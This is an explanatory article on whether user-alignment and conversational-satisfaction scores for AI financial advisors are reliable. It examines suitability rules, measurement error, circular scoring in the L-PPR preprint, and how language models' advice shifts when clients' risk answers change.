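# Can user alignment and conversational satisfaction be measured reliably in AI financial advisors?

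## What an AI financial advisor is scored on, and what makes a score trustworthy

An AI financial advisor is a system that discusses money with a user and recommends investments. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text, like the one behind ChatGPT. Companies and researchers can evaluate an advisor by the returns on the portfolios it suggests, but those take years to observe, so they also score user alignment and conversational satisfaction. User alignment is how closely the advice matches the user's risk preferences and goals. Conversational satisfaction is how good the user, or a judge standing in for the user, finds the dialogue. Whether either score can be trusted depends on what the evaluator compared to produce it and whether repeating the evaluation would give the same result.

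### From questions to a recommendation

A full session has four steps. First, the advisor asks about the user's age, income, savings and debts, what the money is for, when the user will need it, and how the user feels about losing some of it. Researchers call this preference elicitation. Second, the advisor turns the answers into a profile, which may be a label such as "cautious" or a page of notes. Third, it uses the profile to recommend something, such as a fund or a split between shares and bonds. Fourth, it explains why the recommendation suits the user.

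Some products replace many of the questions with data. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a feature for paying users in the United States that reads the balances, transactions, investments and debts in their linked accounts. It also stores facts users volunteer, such as a loan from parents, and uses them in later conversations. The feature cannot move money, and OpenAI says it does not replace professional advice.

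M1, an investing platform in Chicago, launched its AI advisor in October 2026 (Cohen, 2026, *M1 Advisor bets AI can serve clients wealth managers turn away*). M1's advisory arm is registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, and owes its clients a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in their interest. The arm lists 14 employees, none of whom gives investment advice, and nobody reviews accounts client by client. The system cannot place trades, so clients decide whether to follow its recommendations and carry them out themselves.

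M1 and OpenAI both score their systems. M1's chief executive, Brian Barnes, told Cohen that the company evaluates every new model's answers for accuracy, suitability and compliance. OpenAI had more than 50 finance professionals help grade ChatGPT on difficult personal finance tasks, and reported scores of 79 out of 100 for the default model and 82.5 for the Pro version. These scores combine expert-graded quality with accuracy, so a well-tailored answer containing a wrong number could get the same score as a correct but impersonal one. Cohen also mentions research by Saturn, a technology company that serves financial advisors, in which mainstream models got financial questions wrong 57% of the time. Saturn's result doesn't contradict OpenAI's, because the two come from different tests. The companies also have different commercial interests.

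Estimates of how many investors use AI in this way vary between surveys. Opinium's *AI and Investing*, a survey of 836 British retail investors conducted in partnership with the Investment Association in June 2026, found that 54% had used AI for information related to investing. The share was 78% among those aged 18 to 34 and 22% among those aged 55 and over. Professional Paraplanner's *One in four retail investors turn to AI to support financial decisions* (2026) reports 23% for British investors, from a survey by the fund manager Fidelity International. Part of the gap probably comes from the wording, since Opinium asked about ever having looked for information, while Fidelity asked about using AI to help with decisions.

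Surveys covering other countries differ just as widely. In June 2026, YouGov found that 14% of 854 people in the United States who invest without a financial advisor use "AI tools, agents or chatbots" to learn about products or strategies. EY's *Nearly half of global consumers now use AI to guide savings* (2026) reports that 49% of more than 18,000 consumers in 23 countries used AI for savings and investment decisions over six months. These figures cover general chatbots as well as purpose-built advisors, so they show how many people ask AI about investing but give little evidence of how many follow its recommendations.

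### Willing to lose and able to lose

Suppose a 31-year-old client has £40,000 in savings, which she needs in a year for the deposit on a flat. The advisor asks her to rate her comfort with financial risk from 1 to 7, and she answers 7. She likes taking risks, and her answer is sincere.

Her risk tolerance, the amount of financial risk she is willing to take, is high. Her risk capacity, the loss she can afford given her age, income, savings, time horizon and need for cash, is close to zero. If she puts the money in shares and they fall by 30%, she will have £28,000, too little to buy the flat, and no time to wait for a recovery. Other people have more capacity than tolerance. A surgeon with a paid-off house and 25 years to retirement may be able to afford a large loss but be distressed by a small one. Sound advice has to respect both limits, so the lower one should determine how much risk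 the advisor recommends. An advisor that considers only the flat buyer's 7 will recommend the risk she asked for, and she may lose the money she needs for the flat.

Regulators build this distinction into suitability, the standard that advice must fit the client's goals, circumstances, risk tolerance and risk capacity. *2111. Suitability*, a rule from the US brokerage regulator FINRA (the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority), requires a broker to have a reasonable basis to believe that a recommendation suits the customer, given their age, other investments, financial situation and needs, tax status, objectives, experience, time horizon, need for cash and risk tolerance. The broker must also have reason to think the customer can afford any commitment they recommend. Article 25 of MiFID II, the European Union's main directive on investment services, requires firms to find out about the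 client's knowledge and experience, financial situation "including his ability to bear losses", and objectives "including his risk tolerance". The firm must also explain in writing, normally before the transaction, how the advice meets the client's preferences and objectives. *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023), from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), adds that firms must not give the impression that the client decides what is suitable, or rely unduly on the client's self-assessment.

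These rules do not bind every system that people ask for advice. FINRA's rule does not apply where Regulation Best Interest, the SEC's newer standard for brokers' advice to retail customers, does. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority does not regulate general-purpose chatbots, though a tool set up specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within its remit, according to its *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*. Suitability is still the best available standard for evaluating an advisor, because it specifies what an advisor should consider.

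The rules for assessing suitability are also changing. In its *Request to ESMA for technical advice* (2026), the European Commission expects member states to apply a package of amendments to MiFID II from July 2029. Under the political agreement on that package, as summarized in *Political Agreement on the EU Retail Investment Strategy* by the Luxembourg law firm Elvinger Hoss, advisers who recommend diversified, simple and cheap products will no longer have to assess the client's knowledge and experience. By 2030, an AI advisor that recommends such products without asking about experience might no longer lose marks for suitability.

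### Four records of what the user wants

An evaluator scores alignment by comparing the advice with a record of what the user wants. Four kinds of record could be used, and they can conflict for the same client. Suppose the advisor tells the flat buyer to put everything in shares.

| Record | What the evaluator compares the advice with | Likely verdict on the all-share portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Stated answer | Her 7 out of 7 | Excellent match |
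| Full circumstances | The 7, the £40,000, the twelve months, the deposit | Bad match |
| Past choices | What she has bought, held and sold before | Good match, if she used to trade volatile shares |
| Expert's reading | A professional's judgement after seeing her file | Bad match, though experts may differ on how bad |

Clients' stated answers are the easiest record to collect, which largely explains their appeal, but ESMA trusts them least. Under its guidelines, firms should ask what loss clients would accept over a given period rather than whether they feel comfortable with risk, and should ask about income and debts rather than whether clients believe they have enough money to invest. Firms should also look for contradictions, such as a client with little knowledge and an aggressive attitude to risk. One problem with stated answers is that people do not always answer the same risk question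 the same way twice.

A client's stated answers are also easy to influence. ESMA warns of firms inducing clients to update their profiles so that an unsuitable product appears suitable, and suggests checking whether a profile changed in the days just before a recommended purchase. This is gaming a metric, because changing the profile improves its match with the advice without making the advice any better. An AI advisor has more room to influence answers than a paper questionnaire does. If it chats with a client about market gains for ten minutes before asking how she feels about risk, the conversation could change her answer even if nobody intended it.

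Scoring a recommendation against the client's full circumstances comes closest to what the law requires, but no formula turns those circumstances into the right portfolio. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) point out that reasonable advisors will disagree about the allocation for a given client, and that the best portfolio depends on contested assumptions about returns and how investments move together. They therefore vary the client's age, income, time horizon and other details, and measure how much the recommendation changes. If it hardly changes when the horizon shrinks from thirty years to one, something is wrong, whatever the correct portfolio is. But a system could respond to every detail and still adjust the portfolio badly.

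Past choices are harder to misreport than attitudes, but a trading history reflects a person's mistakes as well as their wishes. Someone who sold everything in a crash may have low risk tolerance, may have needed cash for a new roof, or may have panicked and regretted it the next month. An advisor that predicts such behaviour perfectly will score well on alignment, even if it helps the client repeat a mistake.

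Experts can in principle weigh all of this together. Their judgement costs much more than a questionnaire, and its consistency depends on the experts, who have their own views on how much a 31-year-old should hold in shares. An evaluator who uses it ought to have several experts mark the same cases and report how often they agree.

An alignment score such as 0.9 therefore can't be interpreted until the evaluator says which record it is based on. In the first row of the table, the flat buyer's advisor scores close to perfect.

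### Where a satisfaction score comes from

The most direct way to score an advisor is to ask its users. This gives a self-report score, a number that a person assigns to their own attitude or experience. Researchers often use Likert items, in which the user reads a statement such as "The advisor understood my needs" and picks a number from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Strictly, a Likert scale adds up several such items, so that one careless or misread answer affects the total less. Even then, the numbers are less precise than they look, because the step from 5 to 6 may not mean as much as the step from 2 to 3, and one person's 5 may be another's 7.

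Surveys of investors collect similar self-reports. In Opinium's sample, 76% of those who had used AI for investment information or guidance called the information valuable, and 71% would recommend using AI this way to friends and family. The survey did not check whether the information was correct, so these figures measure only users' opinions of it.

A second language model, called an LLM judge, can also rate the dialogue or explanation, at a small fraction of the price of a human panel. Ross and Lo had two judges from different companies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compare pairs of written explanations for investment advice on qualities such as specificity and depth. The two agreed only moderately, with an average kappa between 0.44 and 0.58 depending on the model under test. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means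 complete agreement. If chance alone would make two judges agree half the time, a kappa of 0.5 means that they agree on three cases in four. These judges only had to assess the text in front of them, which is arguably easier than guessing how satisfied a stranger would feel.

The remaining source is behaviour. An evaluator can count how many users come back, how long they stay or how often they act on a recommendation, without asking them anything. But people return for many reasons. Among Opinium's respondents who had used AI when they began investing, 43% said they used it because it was free and 41% because it was quick and convenient, while 31% felt more comfortable putting questions to AI than to a real person. M1 charges no advisory fee until the end of 2027, so a client who stays until then may be staying for the advice or because there is no fee.

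### What a bathroom scale can get wrong

A woman who weighs 73 kilograms steps on a bathroom scale three times in five minutes and reads 70.0, 70.1 and 70.0. The scale is reliable because it gives nearly the same result when she repeats the measurement and nothing has changed. But it is not a valid measure of her weight, because every reading is about three kilograms too low. Validity is how well a measurement captures what it is named after. A different scale that reads 66, 75 and 78 is right on average, but its readings vary too much for any one of them to be much use.

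A score can be accurate and still be misinterpreted. If a scale reports a woman's weight correctly but she treats the number as a measure of her health, calibrating the scale won't correct her mistake. Similarly, a satisfaction score may accurately measure how much a user enjoyed a conversation, but it is a mistake to present it as evidence that the advice was good.

The textbook model of measurement separates the errors:

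observed score = true value + fixed error + random error

Repeating a measurement reveals its random error. With people, researchers usually ask the same group the same question twice and compute the retest correlation, which is 1 when the two sets of answers have a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 when they have no linear relationship. A fixed error doesn't change this correlation. If every client overstates their risk tolerance by one point both times, the retest correlation can still be 1 even though every client's risk score is too high.

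Random error also limits validity. In the standard theory of test scores, a score cannot correlate with anything else more strongly than the square root of its own reliability. If a risk question has a retest correlation of 0.64 and no client's risk tolerance changed between the two tests, the answers cannot correlate above 0.8 with the clients' true risk tolerance. The same limit applies to advice that follows those answers exactly. The alignment score may still be 1.0, because it compares the advice with the clients' answers rather than with their true risk tolerance.

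### Why a film is easier to rate

Much of the practice of rating recommendations comes from products like films, where ratings work reasonably well. Viewers are the best authority on whether they enjoyed a film. They know within two hours, and their enjoyment depends little on luck.

Investors often can't judge the financial advice they rate. The FCA surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them, and found that 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated. About a third expected compensation if AI advice went wrong, which they would not get for advice from a general-purpose chatbot. Most knew that AI can be inaccurate (73%) and understood the need to check its sources (86%), but checking takes knowledge, and ESMA warns that clients tend to overestimate theirs, possibly more so when they deal with an automated system. M1 tells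 its clients that AI may produce plausible but incorrect information and that they should verify important facts themselves, which is hard for people who sought advice because they lacked knowledge. In a laboratory experiment with AI advisors, participants could not tell the better advice from the worse.

Confidence also does not distinguish good judges from bad ones. YouGov found that 54% of self-directed investors who use AI for investment information are very or extremely confident in managing their own money, compared with 35% of all self-directed investors. The survey cannot show whether AI made them confident or confident people took up AI, and YouGov did not test whether they invest better.

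Waiting for investment results does little to help. If one advisor's portfolios earn an average of one percentage point a year more than another's, and the gap has a standard deviation of about ten points from year to year, then the standard error of the average gap after n years is 10 divided by the square root of n. The one-point advantage would take 400 years to reach twice the standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck. Tracking more clients shortens this only to a limited extent, because their portfolios rise and fall with the same markets.

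Over a single year, wrong advice can turn out well by luck. If shares rise in three years out of four, three in four flat buyers who follow the all-share recommendation will finish with more than £40,000 and sincerely give the advisor top marks, while the fourth will be furious about the same advice.

Barnes described two kinds of bad outcome to Cohen. The firm is responsible if M1 fails a client and gives wrong advice as a result, but a holding that merely loses value is part of investing. The distinction is sound, but it is also convenient for a firm, which can attribute most disappointments to ordinary investment losses, and a client whose balance has fallen has little means of arguing. The written statement that MiFID II requires before a transaction offers a way to apply the distinction fairly. Because it records, before anybody knows the result, why the advice was supposed to fit the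 client, an evaluator can judge the flat buyer's portfolio on the day she receives it, against the twelve months and the deposit, and ignore later market movements.

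## A system that reported 0.89 for alignment and 0.93 for satisfaction

In a December 2025 preprint, Li, Gu and Ding described the LLM-based Personalized Portfolio Recommender, or L-PPR, an AI financial advisor that talks with an investor and then builds a portfolio. They reported a User Alignment Score of 0.89 and a Conversational Satisfaction Score of 0.93, on scales that appear to run from 0 to 1. Three other systems scored lower on both. Li, Gu and Ding took the scores as a sign of L-PPR's "enhanced ability to understand user risk preferences". The alignment score can't show that, because L-PPR could misunderstand every user and still score well.

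### Three parts and a reward

In L-PPR, a language model first reads the conversation and produces a risk vector, a short list of numbers describing how much risk the investor seems willing to take. A second program then chooses the portfolio, and a chat agent explains the choice to the investor. The portfolio program was trained by reinforcement learning. It chose portfolios, received a numerical reward for each, and became more likely to choose the kind that received the highest rewards. The training used PPO (proximal policy optimization), which limits how much each round can change the program.

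In simplified form, the reward is:

reward = investment performance + λ × similarity(portfolio, inferred risk vector)

The first term covers everything that depends on financial results, which here came from a simulated market. The similarity term grows as the portfolio's risk gets closer to the risk vector, and λ sets that term's weight. If λ were zero, nothing would lead the program to treat a cautious client differently from a bold one, while a huge λ would make it match the profile and ignore returns.

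Including the similarity term is sensible, but it means that L-PPR was trained on something very close to its own test. The User Alignment Score compares the portfolio with the preferences the system extracted from the conversation, and training had already rewarded the system for making the two agree. Li, Gu and Ding also report that the training loss, a measure of the program's error, fell from about 1.45 to about 0.12, and they read this as evidence that L-PPR balances performance with personal risk. A falling loss shows that a program is getting better at its assigned task, but not whether the risk vector describes the person.

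### When the system misreads the client

In a hypothetical example, risk runs from 0 to 1, and the alignment score is one minus the distance between the portfolio's risk and the client's tolerance. (L-PPR's own formula may differ.) A client's true tolerance is 0.3, but she talks mostly about her brother's profits from chip shares, and the language model infers 0.7. The system then gives her a portfolio with a risk of 0.7, which scores a perfect 1.0 against the inferred tolerance but 0.6 against her true tolerance.

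Now add a crude rival that gives every client a portfolio with a risk of 0.4 and never asks a question.

| Advisor | Portfolio risk | Score against the inferred 0.7 | Score against the true 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows its own inference | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Gives everyone the same portfolio | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

An evaluator who uses the inferred value will pick the wrong advisor for this client. The other, cruder advisor would do badly with bolder clients, but the evaluator cannot tell which clients those are.

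Under the same scoring rule, a portfolio that scores 0.89 is 0.11 away from the inferred risk tolerance. If the inferred tolerance is 0.4 away from the client's actual tolerance, the portfolio is between 0.29 and 0.51 away from the actual tolerance, and its real alignment is between 0.49 and 0.71. The reported 0.89 is sure to be right only if the language model inferred the client's tolerance exactly. To measure the inference error, researchers would have to compare the risk vectors with a record that the system did not produce, such as a client questionnaire that the language model never sees.

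### Grading a system against its own inference

Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, call this kind of problem circularity and measured its effect on search engines. They used Umbrela, a tool in which a language model grades how relevant a document is to a query. When they compared pairs of systems from the 60 best entries in a 2024 search competition, Umbrela's grades and human judges' grades favored different systems in about 8% of pairs. They then re-sorted every system's results by Umbrela's grades and scored them with Umbrela again. Disagreement with the human judges rose to 18% of pairs. Twelve of the re-sorted systems scored above 0.95 with Umbrela, close to perfect, but only between 0.68 and 0.72 with the human judges.

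Human judges rated the re-sorted results higher, so using Umbrela inside a search engine was a good idea. It would be a mistake to also use it to evaluate those results. By the same reasoning, L-PPR should keep the similarity term in its reward, and Li, Gu and Ding should score alignment with a different measure.

Circularity can also distort a comparison when the answer key is only partly based on the work of one of the annotators being compared. Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026), in *Same Output, Different Gold*, studied a benchmark for finding personal information in text. Two annotators had labelled each item, and when they disagreed and nobody adjudicated, an undocumented default almost always kept the first annotator's version. Against the resulting key, the first annotator scored 91.62 and the second 88.79. Against labels that experts had made from scratch for a sample of the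 items, they scored 86.67 and 86.79, so the first annotator's lead of almost three points disappeared.

L-PPR's lead over its rivals may have a similar cause. One rival, mean-variance optimization, is a mathematical method for balancing a portfolio's expected return against its volatility. It doesn't infer preferences from a conversation, so Li, Gu and Ding must have taken the preferences for its alignment score from somewhere else. If they took them from L-PPR's risk vectors, L-PPR was the only system scored against preferences it had inferred itself. Their results section doesn't make the source clear.

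### Feedback and coherence

The satisfaction score has a different weakness. Li, Gu and Ding built it from user feedback, which is a person's opinion of the conversation, and dialogue coherence, which is a property of the text, so one can be high while the other is low. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), a test of coding assistants, has a usable definition of coherence. An LLM judge checks whether each turn follows logically from the earlier ones, and whether the turns together lead towards solving the user's problem. An assistant gets 3 points for meeting both criteria, 2 for meeting one and 1 for meeting neither. Even with criteria this explicit, the judge's agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.51.

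An advisor could do well on such a test and still give bad advice. It might ask the flat buyer sensible questions and summarize her answers correctly, then recommend an all-share portfolio in clear, friendly prose.

A good reply also doesn't guarantee a satisfied user. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used 107 English conversations with ChatGPT in which users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. When GPT-5.1, a model from 2025, tried to identify those replies from their text alone, it scored 20.3% on a measure where random guessing scores 17.8%. It scored 25.9% when it read the user's next message instead. A small model that Saito and colleagues trained on the users' labels scored 32% from the replies and 33% from the users' messages, so the replies did contain some signs of dissatisfaction. But a general-purpose judge without that training missed most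 of them, so evaluators would do better to ask users whether they are satisfied.

The satisfaction score combines dialogue coherence and user feedback, so it is hard to interpret without knowing their weights. Suppose L-PPR's dialogues were perfectly coherent. A score of 0.93 would then mean that users rated the system 0.86 if feedback made up half of the score, but 0.30 if it made up a tenth. Li, Gu and Ding give neither the weights nor the two component scores in their results or conclusion.

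*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) shows how to report a composite score properly. It tests models on requests that require looking up information with software tools, and an LLM judge rates each dialogue on five qualities. The paper gives the weights (0.30 for correctness, 0.20 each for consistency, relevance and efficiency, and 0.10 for adaptability) and separately reports how often the model gave users what they had asked for. The nine models scored between 0.65 and 0.82 for dialogue, but the best fulfilled every request in only 39.8% of conversations, and the two measures could rank the models very differently. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) found a similar difference between task completion and meeting users' needs, using simulated users. Assistants completed the most tasks for a self-doubting user who wanted a questioned fact checked against the records (78.71 on average), but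 met that user's needs least often (37.13).

For a financial advisor, higher satisfaction may come with worse alignment. In *Substance over Style* (2025), users of coaching agents were more satisfied when the agent had an engaging personality and less satisfied when it explored the motives behind their goals. The second finding depends heavily on one agent that asked many questions and that users disliked, so it may not apply to better-designed agents. Still, asking what the money is for is a basic part of learning a client's preferences. An advisor that skips the question could please its clients while understanding them less, and training it on user approval would make the problem worse. L-PPR's alignment score would not detect this, because the portfolio would still match whatever preferences the system had inferred.

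### Who supplied the feedback

Li, Gu and Ding list the absence of real-world behavioural data among their study's limitations, so it is unclear whether people or simulated users supplied the feedback. This matters because language models can rate conversations more highly than people do. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025), language models playing the user rated their own conversations above 1.9 out of 2 on average for each of detail, practical usefulness and diversity, while human users' average ratings were between 1.57 and 1.66. On a scale from 0 to 1, those ratings are about 0.95 or more for the language models and about 0.8 for the people. The tasks were different, but the comparison suggests that 0.93 would be excellent if the users were people but ordinary if they were language models.

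A third possibility is that outsiders read the transcripts and guessed how the user felt. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 124 crowd workers and 200 conversations about films. A single worker's satisfaction rating had a reliability of 0.30, and averaging the ratings of about five workers raised it to 0.69. One outsider's ratings could therefore correlate with users' real satisfaction at 0.55 at most (the square root of 0.30), and the average of five at 0.83 at most.

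### Satisfied with a system that does not talk

The results for the three rival systems, or baselines, are the strangest part of the study.

| System | Annualized return | Alignment | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-variance optimization | 8.42% | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Reinforcement learning without a language model | 11.87% | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Advisor based on BERT, an older language model | 10.54% | 0.74 | 0.82 |
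| L-PPR | 14.63% | 0.89 | 0.93 |

The first two methods take in market data and output portfolio weights. They do not hold conversations, yet they received conversational satisfaction scores of 0.60 and 0.71. Li, Gu and Ding do not explain how they obtained these scores. They may have attached the same chat agent to every system so that each could present its portfolio. That would be a reasonable design, but the scores would then depend partly on an agent that the baselines do not normally have. Users may instead have rated the portfolios alone. In that case, there was no conversation to assess for coherence, one of the score's two components. If coherence was then scored as zero and the two components had equal weight, neither method could have scored above 0.50.

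The two scores also put the four systems in the same order, and their correlation is 0.99. Müller and colleagues found that their crowd workers' ratings of accuracy, trust, usefulness and satisfaction mostly reflected a single impression of quality, which psychologists call a halo effect. Four systems are too few to prove a halo effect here, and people might be more satisfied with portfolios that fit them better. But the table offers little evidence that the alignment and satisfaction scores measure different things.

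### What the numbers support

Li, Gu and Ding can fairly claim that L-PPR earned more than three baselines in a simulated market, with a smaller maximum fall from a peak (15.1%, against 18.3% to 22.6%). They can also claim that its portfolios closely matched the preferences it had extracted, which is a useful check that the portfolio program follows the language model's output. Their evidence doesn't show that L-PPR understands investors or that investors would enjoy talking to it.

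They also write that both scores "significantly exceed those of other models", but they report no statistical test or error bars. Whether chance could explain the differences depends on how many people gave ratings and how much those ratings varied. In *Should We Tailor the Talk?* (2025), users rated their satisfaction with a conversational recommender at 4.34 on a 7-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.35, or about 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. If ratings of L-PPR varied as much and 20 people had rated each system, L-PPR's lead of 0.11 over the BERT advisor would have a margin of error of about 0.14, so chance could explain it. With 500 people per system, the margin would be about 0.03. Ratings near the top of a scale usually vary less, which would shrink both margins.

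Missing error bars are common. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, though 78.2% defined what they were measuring. It would be unfair to judge the field by Li, Gu and Ding's preprint alone, because research on conversational recommenders often reports satisfaction in much more detail. *Evaluating User Experience in Conversational Recommender Systems* (Mahmud, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 23 user studies, of which 18 measured satisfaction. Many state the number of participants, the questionnaire, the rating scale and the statistical test.

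### What it would take to reproduce either score

Readers can't check the 0.89 or the 0.93 for mistakes as they could a measure with a published formula. Li, Gu and Ding also report the Calmar ratio, a standard measure that is normally the annualized return divided by the largest fall from a peak. For L-PPR that gives 14.63 / 15.1 = 0.97, but they list 0.63. Their figures for the reinforcement-learning and BERT baselines are also lower than the division gives. They may have calculated the ratio over a different period, but a reader who notices the gap can at least ask.

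Bernard and Balog (2025), in *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems*, give a formula for every measure they use, so they could test which ones follow user satisfaction. In 467 conversations between real users and nine film recommenders, a standard accuracy measure ranked the systems almost independently of user satisfaction (a rank correlation of 0.07). The number of accepted recommendations per turn matched the satisfaction ranking much more closely, with a correlation of 0.78.

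Readers also need to know which language model did which job. *Fund2Persona* (2026), which builds simulated financial advisors from the records of real funds, names one model for constructing and judging the advisors and another for generating the dialogues. Models tend to overrate their own work. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), all eleven models tested scored their own conversations too high, by 2.6 points on average and 12.9 at worst. If the model behind L-PPR's chat agent also graded the agent's coherence, the 0.93 may be inflated.

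To reproduce the two scores, a reader would need the following:

| What to publish | For the alignment score | For the satisfaction score |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Which record of the client's preferences counts as correct, and who produced it | The question that users answered, and the criteria for coherence |
| Formula | How to calculate the portfolio's risk and its distance from the preferences | How ratings and coherence become one number, with the weights |
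| Participants | How many clients, and whether they were real | How many raters, and whether they took part in the conversations |
| Models | The model that inferred the preferences | The model that talked and the model that graded |
| Baselines | The preferences each baseline received, and the record used to score it | What users saw from a system that cannot talk |
| Components | The error in the inferred preferences | Feedback and coherence as separate scores |
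| Uncertainty | The variation between clients and between repeated runs | The spread of the ratings and a margin of error |

Much of the table follows Bean and colleagues' advice to define what is being measured, score its components separately and report uncertainty. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) tells reviewers to ask for similar information, and to question papers that don't distinguish a broad quality from the particular metric used to measure it.

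Li, Gu and Ding could fill in most of the table from their own files, but the error in the inferred preferences requires an independent record of what each client wanted. If they never collected one, they would have to choose what kind to collect, and that choice affects the score. *Conv-FinRe* (2026), a benchmark for stock recommendations, keeps four references separate for this reason, including what users chose and a ranking calculated from their inferred preferences. The simplest record is a client's own answer to a question about risk, provided she would give the same answer again next month.

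## Asking the same person twice: how an unstable risk answer changes the advice

Many people answer a risk question differently when they hear it again. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens and how it changes the advice of seven language models. Their audit doesn't require knowing the right portfolio, because a client whose circumstances and preferences haven't changed should get roughly the same advice each time.

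### How often people change their answer

Most of the data comes from the Survey of Consumer Finances, which the US Federal Reserve normally carries out every three years with new households. In 2009 the Fed went back to the households it had interviewed in 2007, and almost 89% of those eligible took part again (Bricker, Bucks and colleagues, 2011, *Surveying the Aftermath of the Storm*). Both times, respondents picked one of four statements about financial risk, ranging from "Not willing to take any financial risks" to a willingness to take substantial risks for substantial returns.

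In 3,712 households, the same person answered both times. Of these people, 41% chose a different statement the second time, and 7.5% moved by at least two levels. The retest correlation was 0.47. It measures whether people keep their rank relative to one another, so it can be this low even though 59% repeated their answer.

Some of the changed answers probably reflected real changes in attitude, because a financial crisis separated the interviews. A broad index of US shares fell 39% during 2008, and Bricker and colleagues found that 63% of families had lost wealth by the second interview, in 2009, and that most wanted larger emergency savings. But the average answer rose only from 1.72 to 1.83 on a scale of 1 to 4, so the crisis did not push everyone in the same direction.

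A second dataset, from the Basel–Berlin Risk Study, does not overlap with the crisis. Young adults in Switzerland and Germany rated their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10, and some did so again six months later. Among the 171 people whose answers Bakshi and colleagues used, the retest correlation was 0.57, and 36% changed their answer by two points or more. If these correlations measure reliability, the square-root limit means that the answers' correlation with people's true risk tolerance cannot exceed 0.69 in the US panel or 0.75 in the European study.

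*How Much Does Risk Tolerance Change?* (Sahm, 2007) offers some evidence that much of this instability is noise. About 12,000 Americans aged 45 to 70 were asked to choose between two imaginary jobs, one with a secure income and one that might double their income or cut it. Nearly half of those asked again switched answers, and the rank correlation between a person's two answers was only 0.18. Yet Sahm's estimates of risk tolerance barely changed when people lost a job, were diagnosed with a serious illness, or became richer or poorer. The estimates declined modestly with age and rose when the economy improved. If events this large barely change risk tolerance, ordinary life is unlikely to explain why so many people switched. However, Sahm's model assumes part of this conclusion, because it treats any change it cannot link to a recorded circumstance as a response error. The income question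 is also harder than a simple rating and probably produces more mistakes.

### Games, gambles and longer questionnaires

An advisor could instead watch what clients do in a game with real money, since people may describe themselves as bolder than they are. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) tested this idea in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*. They gave 39 measures of risk taking to the full Basel–Berlin sample of 1,507 adults, including questionnaires, lotteries, a balloon-pumping game and questions about habits such as smoking. Six months later, 109 of the adults repeated all the measures. The average retest correlation was 0.68 for self-reported attitudes and 0.46 for the behavioural tasks.

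The behavioural measures also correlated weakly with one another, at 0.08 on average, so a client who looks bold in one game could easily look timid in the next. *Risk Preference* (Mata, Frey and colleagues, 2018) reports that results did not improve when Pedroni and colleagues (2017) fitted formal models of decision-making to people's choices. The gap between the methods grows over longer periods. Mata and colleagues estimate that after five years, self-reports correlate at about 0.5 with the original answers, but lottery choices at only about 0.2.

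*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the largest synthesis, reaches a similar conclusion. It combined data on 358 measures and 579,114 respondents, and estimated reliability at 0.61 for self-reported attitudes and 0.25 for behavioural measures. A plain question, though flawed, is therefore a better starting point for an AI advisor than a game.

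Bagaïni and colleagues found measures with multiple items considerably more reliable than single questions. When Frey and colleagues extracted a general factor from their whole set of measures, its retest correlation was 0.85. However, this factor would be an odd basis for a portfolio because it describes willingness to take risks across life, including with alcohol and extreme sports. Frey and colleagues needed a separate, less stable factor to capture financial risk. An advisor that used the general factor would therefore gain reliability but lose some validity.

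### Seven models and 800 households

Bakshi and colleagues drew 800 households from the US panel, all with at least $5,000 in financial assets, and wrote a short profile of each. One describes a 46-year-old with a high school diploma, an income of $43,000, a net worth of $219,000 and $37,000 in savings and investments, who is willing to take average risks for average returns. The models recommended what percentage of the financial assets to hold in shares. Each model saw every household at least twice, once with the household's risk answer from 2007 and once with its answer from 2009. Everything else in the profile stayed at its 2007 value.

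A model's swing is the average difference, in percentage points, between its two recommendations for the same household. As a control, the models also received the same prompt twice for each of the first 200 households.

| Model | Swing, all households | Swing, if the answer changed | Same prompt twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
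| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

The changes in the first column look small because they include everyone who gave the same answer both times. Among people who changed their answer, the recommended allocation to shares moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average. For a client with $37,000, a different answer would move about $9,000 to $13,000 into or out of shares. Repeating the same prompt moved the allocation by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so the models' randomness explains very little of the change.

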